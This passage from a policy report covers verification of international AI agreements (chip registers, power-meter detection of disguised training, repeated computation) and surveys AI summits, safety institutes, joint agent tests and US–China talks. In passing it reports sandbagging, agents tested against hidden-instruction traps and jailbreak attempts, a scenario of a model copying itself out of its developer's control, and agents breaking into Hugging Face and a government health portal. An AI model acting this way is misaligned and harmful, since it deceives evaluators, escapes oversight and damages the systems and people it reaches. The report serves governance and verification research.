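Even perfect verification would not make a bad rule useful, because inspectors could confirm that a model scored below some limit on a test without knowing whether the test measured the danger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also lists "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as an open problem.

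Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They expect rules on what data centres compute, which states could not verify in 2025, to become verifiable within those five years. For detecting and responding to AI emergencies, their rating moves only from "no" to "maybe", and they rated detailed limits on AI-enabled weapons as hard to verify at both dates. The ratings are based on pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites.

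### Counting chips and finding data centres

Aarne and Petrie propose in their paper on hardware guarantees that an international body track powerful chips from the factory onward, using a register of chip factories, chips and the data centres that hold them. Inspectors could compare the chips in a data centre with the register and ask about any that were missing. National intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites.

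Random checks can make a small number of inspectors effective. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into a factory's output and testers examined one device in every thousand at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one doctored device. Examining three in every thousand would raise the chance to 95 per cent. The testers would still have to recognise the fault.

A register would miss many of the chips that companies bought before it existed. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a register that excluded them would leave a gap. Better chips and training methods also let a violator do more with less equipment every year. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most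 advanced systems while governments prepare for many others to have the same capabilities.

### Chips that report on their own use

A chip with *secure boot* runs only approved system software. If two rivals approved the software together, it could log what the chip did and sign the log with a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. *Confidential computing*, a related feature that some AI chips already have, lets two parties feed secret data into a program that both have examined and get back only the answer. An inspector could then run a secret test on a secret model and learn only whether it passed. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

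China would also have to trust logs from chips designed by an American company, and the United States would have to trust logs from Huawei's chips. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. They think buyers could accept this even if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

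These devices are still only a proposal, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as requiring research and development. Harack and colleagues expect that, once an acceptable new chip had been designed, it would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. Equipment outside the chip could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work, and could use older manufacturing methods that are easier for both sides to check.

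### Repeating some of the work

Inspectors can check a company's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. During the run, the company saves the state of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a *hash* of each saved state, and of the data and code. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the original but does not reveal its contents. Later, the inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random, and the company sends the files for those stretches to a secure computer. The computer checks the files against the hashes and repeats the training from one saved state to the next. If the results don't match, something in the company's account is probably false.

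If a company falsified 1 per cent of the stretches, checking 300 at random would catch it 95 per cent of the time. In a run of 100,000 stretches, that means repeating only 0.3 per cent of the work. The same check would almost certainly miss a single false stretch, so this method is better at finding large violations than small ones.

The files would contain a company's most valuable secrets, so it matters who owns the secure computer. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together. It would take in the secret files and release only a verdict. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues more generally that new tools could let states and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets. If this is right, AI agreements could avoid much of the trade-off that blocked earlier agreements. But the neutral data centre would become one of the world's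 most attractive targets for spies.

AI chips do many calculations at once and round the results, so honestly repeating a computation may give a slightly different result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes such checks for business customers, accepts any result within a set tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), which covers checks between rival nations, aims to reproduce a model's answers exactly, because a cheat could use the tolerance to hide messages or extra computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a mathematical check that takes milliseconds, where earlier ones took minutes, but it covers only a model's answers and assumes the model was trained correctly.

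Repeating declared work does not reveal work that a company never declared. Inspectors would also need to know how much computing the chips had done in total, or what had left the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The taps would hash everything that passed, so an auditor could later ask for the original data and check it against the hashes. Another device would remove hidden signals, which is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of secret work through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

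### People who know about a violation

Human sources have a better historical record than most of this technology. Inspectors discovered much of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 gave the West its first detailed account of the Soviet programme. Both programmes had been running for years by then, and neither discovery came from a scheduled inspection.

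An AI agreement could make such discoveries less dependent on luck by giving staff a protected way to report violations and a reward for doing so, and by letting inspectors interview them separately and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation within a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people.

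Harack and colleagues think that an agreement should not rely on personnel alone, because people can be unreliable and contact with them creates security problems. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three of six largely independent layers of verification. The other three are features built into the chips, network taps and physical sensors such as power meters. Two independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch three-quarters. But a government that had silenced its staff might also have tampered with its chips, so the layers may fail together more often than independent layers would.

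### What researchers have tested

The most detailed tests concern electricity use. When thousands of chips train one model together, they all compute for a moment and then exchange results, using less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the power use of the whole data centre rises and falls regularly. A chip answering users' questions has a less regular pattern of power use.

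*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses five-second recordings from a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, an AI chip for data centres. It tests 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the power supply of an entire data centre. Each team also tried to disguise AI training.

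| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the readings | Software on the chip | Probe on one chip's cables | Meter for the whole data centre |
| Data | Nine types of real chip | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one real chip | Simulation only |
| Without disguise | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly | 97% classified correctly | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes |
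| With disguise | 43–87% correct on the hardest workloads | At least 99% of training detected for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

The first method is the least reliable, because the operator controls the software that produces the readings and could forge them. An inspector's own probe or meter avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule, but they wrote the rule for that disguise, so a new one might still go undetected.

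Disguising a training run took extra time or computing in both tests that used external measurements. It slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. In small-scale trials by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that worked best against their detector required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model. At that rate, a run that normally takes three months would take about six to eleven months on the same chips if disguised. Even imperfect measurements could therefore give the other side more time.

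The simulated meter had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute reading. With 288 readings a day, a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms daily. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. If inspectors ran it daily at 100 data centres, they would get a false alarm about every ten days and would need a routine way to ask about it. Other work with a regular cycle could also look like training. Nobody has yet tried the method on the power supply of a real data centre.

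Meters also involve a trade-off between transparency and security. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover parts of models and even users' text. Their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, so a slower probe might be enough for an inspector and less useful to a spy. A meter for the whole building, which would be the closest AI equivalent to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, would probably reveal even less.

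Larger trials had started by the middle of 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is a better design than letting developers judge their own work, but Amodo, itself one of the developers, gives no results for either project.

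Few governments are ready to use such tools. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led group with many Chinese companies and some foreign experts, examined public information on 24 countries and found most of them weaker on verification and compliance than on institutions and organisation. The report calls for coordinated verification of safety commitments, a small sign that the idea has supporters in China as well as the West. But it does not cover military AI, where states would find inspection hardest to accept, and it does not represent the Chinese government's position.

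Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep AI data centres away from other sensitive sites, such as those with advanced military hardware. This costs little if states plan for it before building. It would also avoid the problem inspectors faced at Saddam Hussein's palaces, where they could not look for weapons without learning how he protected himself.

### Whether discovery would come in time

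The IAEA bases its inspection schedules on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into a weapon. It aims to notice within a month if enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb goes missing. For low-enriched uranium, which takes much more work to make into a bomb, it allows a year.

The equivalent period for AI depends on the violation. In Gan's model of a freeze, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 over the first two years. Suppose a power meter flags a secret run after a day, the two governments spend three weeks on questions and a site visit, the leader takes a month to decide what to do, and its companies need two months to restart. The response takes about 3.7 months, so even two years into the freeze, the leader's companies would restart before the follower caught up.

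If the run is in a secret data centre that intelligence agencies take six months to find, the response takes 9.7 months. That is fast enough at the start of the freeze but far too slow two years later. The periods for discovery and response are invented, but they suggest that better meters in known data centres would do little to strengthen an agreement if finding unknown ones remained slow. Gan's estimate of monitoring costs also excludes the security risk of letting a rival inspect the sites.

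A delay can also matter more late in a race than early on. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a developer working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It makes half of that progress in the last three months. Quarterly inspections might be too infrequent by then, even though they would have been adequate a year earlier.

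Some violations would be over before any inspector could react. Someone who took a finished model out of a protected data centre could make more copies within hours, and a meter that detected the removal the next day could not undo it. Most of Baker and colleagues' six layers would also be poor at detecting a small group using a dangerous model on a few chips. The researchers think only network taps and the chips' own security features might keep a model contained and account for all its uses. Neither is yet secure enough for rivals to rely on.

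## AI summits, institutes and international rules since 2023

Since 2023, governments have addressed AI safety through summits, testing institutes, reporting schemes, expert panels and a few treaties, all of them looser than an agreement giving inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre, which does not yet exist. Most of these arrangements require so little of states that compliance would not be strong evidence of their effect, and decisions that a government would not have made otherwise are more useful evidence.

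### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration saying that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to keep talking and to study the risks together, but the declaration did not require anyone to hold back a model. Three more summits followed. The table shows whether the United States and China signed the main statement by ministers or leaders at each one.

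| Summit | United States signed | China signed | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | A plan to identify risks together, and a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | A plan to define thresholds for severe risks, and safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | Principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
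| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on access to AI and its uses |

The signatures are a poor guide to which governments worry about AI. Britain had done more than almost any other country to test advanced models, yet it refused to sign in Paris because it said the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. China signed in Paris but not in Seoul, where the statement was more specific about severe risks. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries signed a text with no concrete commitments. Britain had invited far fewer countries to Bletchley, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, this is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect, since states sign more readily when a text asks for less.

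The Seoul summit probably had an effect, though more on companies than on states. Sixteen AI companies, including Zhipu from China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such documents before Seoul, so the promise required little more of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which had not, all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. That timing is hard to explain without the summit.

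It is less clear whether the frameworks made anyone more careful. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the Seoul commitments included no penalty for ignoring them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without similar ones. A player in an assurance game would do the same. This means one careless company could release the others from their promises.

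### Where the safety institutes came from

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Between November 2023 and early 2025, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France all founded one or gave the job to an existing body, and most chose almost the same name. If the summits influenced what governments did, these institutes should show some evidence of it.

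The earliest institutes grew largely out of domestic policy. In April 2023, about six weeks before it announced the summit, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The taskforce later became the British institute. In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that gave AI testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London two days later, on the first day of the summit. The summit may well have determined the American institute's name and the date of its announcement, but the order covered far more than the summit did and had taken months to prepare. The EU's AI Office, which plays a similar role, exists mainly to enforce a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021.

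The summits seem to have mattered more for some of the later institutes. South Korea opened its institute six months after hosting the Seoul summit. France announced its own ten days before the Paris summit, by linking several existing public bodies. Host governments want an achievement to present, and this one was easier to deliver because it cost little. In Seoul, Australia signed a declaration supporting efforts to create or expand such institutes, and in November 2024 it became a founding member of their international network, although it had no institute. It announced one a year later. The international commitment came before the domestic decision, as it would if it had influenced that decision, but Australian campaigners had also been pressing for an institute.

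The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which alarmed many governments at about the same time, could explain much of the rest. Most signatories of the Bletchley declaration did not found an institute, so signing it was not enough to produce one. Britain and the United States would probably have set up something similar without a summit. The summits probably affected at least the timing and form of the institutes in South Korea, France and Australia.

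The institutes have also survived political changes. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, three days after the Paris summit. This fits Keohane's argument that an institution is easier to maintain than to create. But each government decided what its institute was for, and no international partner could hold either government to the original purpose.

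The British institute's first report on trends in frontier AI drew on research into more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference, so the report gives the government information that it would otherwise have to get from the companies. But the institute has no legal power to stop a release, and its tests restrain a company only if the company or the government acts on them.

### What the institutes did together

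The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership has not required any of them to delay a model or accept another member's test results. The network has mainly produced three joint tests and some guidance on testing.

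| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed, two in each of two strands |
| Tasks | School maths, reading and general knowledge | Requests involving crime, private data or copying, and attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |
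| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 in the fraud and leaks strand |
| Main result | Scores differed because of small choices by the testers | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Safeguards were weaker when models acted as agents |

The first test checked whether three governments could test the same model and get the same result. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's team at first found that Llama solved 89.9 per cent of the school maths problems, while the American team got 96.4 per cent. The teams shared their code and logs, went through the model's answers together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different software to read them. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent.

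On a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote their instructions to the model in different ways. The same model scored 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 73.3 for the British team. Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model that scored 80 or more on some dangerous skill. With differences like these, the United States would have to ban the model while Singapore and Britain could allow it, even though nobody had cheated. The three teams met every week and were on good terms, so they could sort out such a disagreement, but two rival states might each assume that the other had rigged the test. A standing communication channel between their testers could be useful for this reason alone.

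For the second test, the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that both models' safety in every language was within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The models were worst at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. In several languages, including Mandarin and Malay, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. People had to check the answers because the AI model that graded them missed subtle cases.

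The third test covered AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the strand on fraud and leaks, which used about 160 tasks before translation. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better of the two agents passed about 57 per cent of the tasks in its best language and the other about 35 per cent. In the earlier test of conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99 per cent.

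These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. The two models used as judges disagreed with human judges in 23 and 28 per cent of cases, mostly because they were too lenient. UK AISI treats the safety results as only indicative and says the main aim was to improve the methods.

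Members played different parts in this work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records of all three tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and their tools, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth alone does not explain the difference. They warn that the records may be incomplete and that some members may have preferred a smaller role. They also note that the automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where a government would most need local people to check the results.

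A government that cannot repeat a test has to trust the government that ran it. Canada can probably trust Britain, but China and the United States would each want to run the test themselves. China is not a member of the network, although it has bodies that do similar work, such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. More tests like the network's first joint test could be an easy way to involve China. That test used public questions and a model that anyone could download, so taking part would have revealed no secrets.

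American involvement has also become less visible. The American institute helped to lead the first test but is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted in its headline. The United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul in 2026. By then, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports, the network had finished its first guidance on how outside evaluators should choose tests, record their settings and get the best performance out of a model.

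It is hard to trace any decision about a model to this work. Developers had already made the models used in the first two tests available for anyone to download, so a bad result could not have delayed their release. The guidance may be more important in the long run, because a future agreement on testing would need common methods of measuring danger, although such methods don't give either side a reason to stop.

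### Rules for governments and companies

The first international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan, but not China. Countries that join must make sure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to complain, and report to the other parties on what they have done.

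The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Even once in force, it will barely apply to a race for frontier AI. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts most research and development on systems not yet in use, including much of a training run.

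The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, took a lighter approach, agreeing in October 2023, under Japan's presidency, on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they follow the code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers but does not audit them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. This arrangement is close to the pledge-and-review games, in which a review had a much clearer effect on how much players promised than on how much they contributed.

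The G7 Research Group, made up of researchers and students at the University of Toronto, tracks whether G7 members keep their summit promises, including those on AI. For a sample of commitments from each summit, it gives every member a score of 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then converts the average to a percentage. If four of the eight members (the EU counts as one) comply fully, three comply partly and one does nothing, the average is 0.375, which becomes 69 per cent. If all eight complied only partly, the group would still score 50 per cent.

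These scores are useful for finding broken promises, but they cannot show that a promise had any effect. A government gets full marks for a policy it was going to adopt anyway. The scores also depend on which commitments the group selects and how the leaders worded them. A promise to "advance discussions" on AI is easy to keep, and a member that keeps it gets the same score as one that passes a difficult law.

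The European Union has gone much further. The duties in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the World Internet Conference. Developers of the most capable models have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the EU can fine those that don't. The 27 member states accept these rules because they already share a court, a commission and a market. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, are not members, so the Act reaches their companies because they want to sell in Europe, much as port inspections reached foreign tankers. The Act does not cover systems built only for military use.

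### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN is the one body to which nearly all states belong, including the United States and China. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can oblige a state to do anything. The panel's 40 experts are meant to summarise evidence without telling governments what to do, and military AI is outside their scope. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva the same month.

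China has said for years that it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a Chinese-led group, makes the same case and criticises export controls and "technological blockades". China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation is meant to keep the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

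The founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Seven more countries, among them Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). By November, China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about a foreign ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and on building skills in poorer countries.

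A poorer country can gain a lot from joining such an organisation without giving anything up, so its membership is little evidence of whether the organisation could restrain a frontier developer. Apart from China, none of the first 29 members is home to a leading frontier AI company. Kenya is the only member of the institutes' network that appears in the full list published by the website Supercar Blondie in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. Washington's closest partners dominate the network and Beijing's invitees dominate the new organisation, as we would expect from the selection effect.

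The new organisation could still become useful. At the July conference where Xi Jinping announced it, the chair's statement called for early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing a crisis. If members agreed on a common form for reporting AI accidents, for example, China would have some experience using it before having to exchange such reports with the United States. But for now crisis management is an aspiration, and the spokesman did not list it among the organisation's priorities.

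### Scientists as a channel

Governments may find it easier to let scientists agree on facts than to negotiate limits on AI. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a review of the evidence on AI risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts work on each edition, and the advisory panel has members nominated by some 30 countries, including China. The report sets out what researchers know and where they disagree, but makes no policy recommendations. The United States supported the first full edition in January 2025 but did not back the second, in February 2026.

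Less official contacts between the United States and China have continued. In May 2026, Singapore's government held a scientific exchange on AI safety, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a shared list of research priorities. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and several government institutes. One priority was to develop tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Both countries could use such tests without revealing much about their best systems, and in the race models this is the safer sort of information to exchange.

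There is some evidence that this information crosses borders. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report, whose leaders came from Beijing and Cambridge, relies on the International AI Safety Report for part of its account of how AI helps hackers, and also discusses the loss of control over very capable systems as a possible catastrophe. Krasner would expect this kind of shared belief in a regime, and Sullivan thought it was missing among the Chinese officials he met, although the report is not an official statement of the Chinese government's views.

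However, the same report says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Judging by the experiments on disaster thresholds, scientific reports would have to identify dangerous systems much more precisely before they changed what two governments do.

### What nobody has coordinated

Most of these arrangements are meant to prevent accidents. Mengesha argues that companies' safety frameworks are also biased toward prevention. They describe which test results should trigger more safeguards inside the company, but include little about how it would work with governments, cloud companies and other developers after something went wrong.

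One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Suppose the copies run on servers in three countries. The developer might want the servers left on to trace the copies. One government might order the servers shut down at once, while another might treat the copies as a foreign cyberattack. Each response could be sensible on its own, but together they could destroy the evidence and start a diplomatic crisis.

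Mengesha proposes a registry to find such conflicts in advance. A public authority would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of power grids and similar systems, and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and clashes. To discourage empty promises, a company might have to put up money that it would lose if it did not follow its plan.

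Most countries would start with little in place. In the World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries, about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises were also less developed. The survey may have missed secret arrangements between security agencies, but a developer or foreign government couldn't rely on a procedure it didn't know about.

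The registry seems workable within one country, since a government could make companies file their plans. Between the United States and China, no authority could collect the money or punish a false plan. Each side might also study the other's plan to learn how far it could go without provoking a response. The two countries could still exchange the less sensitive parts, such as which office would take charge and whether it would ask for servers to stay on. Mengesha thinks that being open about plans might improve coordination a lot even without a legal duty, but does not test this.

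### Agreement without negotiation

Some scholars think that formal agreements attract too much attention. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, a July article for Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, Turbov (2026) argued that international bodies are already converging on AI without negotiating with each other. His team analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the South-East Asian association ASEAN. They expected to find rival camps but found similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for what algorithms decide, protecting data and helping workers adapt.

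Turbov believes this kind of convergence will last longer than negotiated agreements. A treaty can collapse when relations worsen or a new government takes office. When several bodies have separately reached the same conclusion because they face the same problem, a quarrel between two of them doesn't remove that problem. He adds that their rules can differ as long as they achieve the same thing. ASEAN, for example, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC wants human officials to make the final decision. In his view, both make AI answerable to the people it affects.

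That last judgement is debatable, because a woman who learns that an algorithm rejected her loan may still have nobody to appeal to. The convergence may also be less independent than it looks. Turbov points out that the OECD's AI principles, which were voluntary when it adopted them in 2019, later became a baseline for the G20 and for national strategies, which looks more like borrowing from a negotiated text. He also does not compare how long the two kinds of agreement have lasted, so his claim about durability is plausible but doesn't have much evidence behind it yet.

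The history of the safety institutes partly supports Turbov. The British and American institutes grew out of domestic concerns, and they kept going after the summit declarations stopped emphasizing safety. But a government may want testing, better data protection and help for workers whatever other governments do. In Keohane's terms, much of what Turbov describes is harmony, where nobody has to give anything up. Slowing down frontier AI is different if each government would do it only when it was fairly sure that its rival would too. Two governments could then warn about the danger in their strategies, read each other's warnings, and still keep racing.

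## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have tried twice to set up regular talks on AI. The first attempt lasted about a year and produced a single statement on nuclear weapons. The second began in May 2026 and led to the September agreement on an incident channel.

### The first attempt

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials should discuss the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI. If so, China's leaders were open to such a line well before the incidents of 2026.

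US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Americans had high hopes, but the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. The delegations were also badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

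The two governments may also have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter post on Chinese technology policy, suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate. Washington wanted a specialised exchange about risk. Chinese officials could hardly discuss the whole relationship without mentioning chips, and the Americans took this as a change of subject.

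Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* said that China's account of the meeting showed "very limited consensus". That August, a Chinese press release pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it did not take place before Biden left office.

In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The commitment was shallow for the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in 2022. China conceded slightly more because it had not publicly taken this position before, but outsiders cannot tell whether it had ever planned anything else. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial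 Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, describes the results of the talks as modest.

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem very interested. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the dialogue lapsed after the change of president mainly because of how the Americans had staffed it. A permanent office might have kept in touch with Beijing, as the nuclear risk centres did with Moscow after Russia suspended New START, but it could not have made the new president want talks.

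### What brought the talks back

In May 2026, shortly before Trump visited Beijing, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had led the two governments to consider an emergency channel again. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within weeks.

The presidents agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI. Both countries were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Misuse was an easier topic to start with than loss of control, because neither government had to accept the other's view of where AI was heading.

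The talks soon became part of the trade negotiations. In July, sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The two teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At those meetings, Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

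By then there had been several real incidents of the kind a line for AI accidents is meant to handle. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into an Australian government health portal.

### Experts outside government

Scholars and former officials from the two countries also hold unofficial dialogues. One series involves the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a meeting where experts compared their definitions of "loss of control" and worked through scenarios, including one about AI systems that behave inconsistently. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on the statement the two presidents had already made in Lima.

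At another unofficial dialogue, on the digital economy in October 2025, both delegations agreed in a consensus text that AI poses systemic risks no country can deal with alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). Official AI talks had lapsed at the time, but at least some people on both sides were still discussing the subject.

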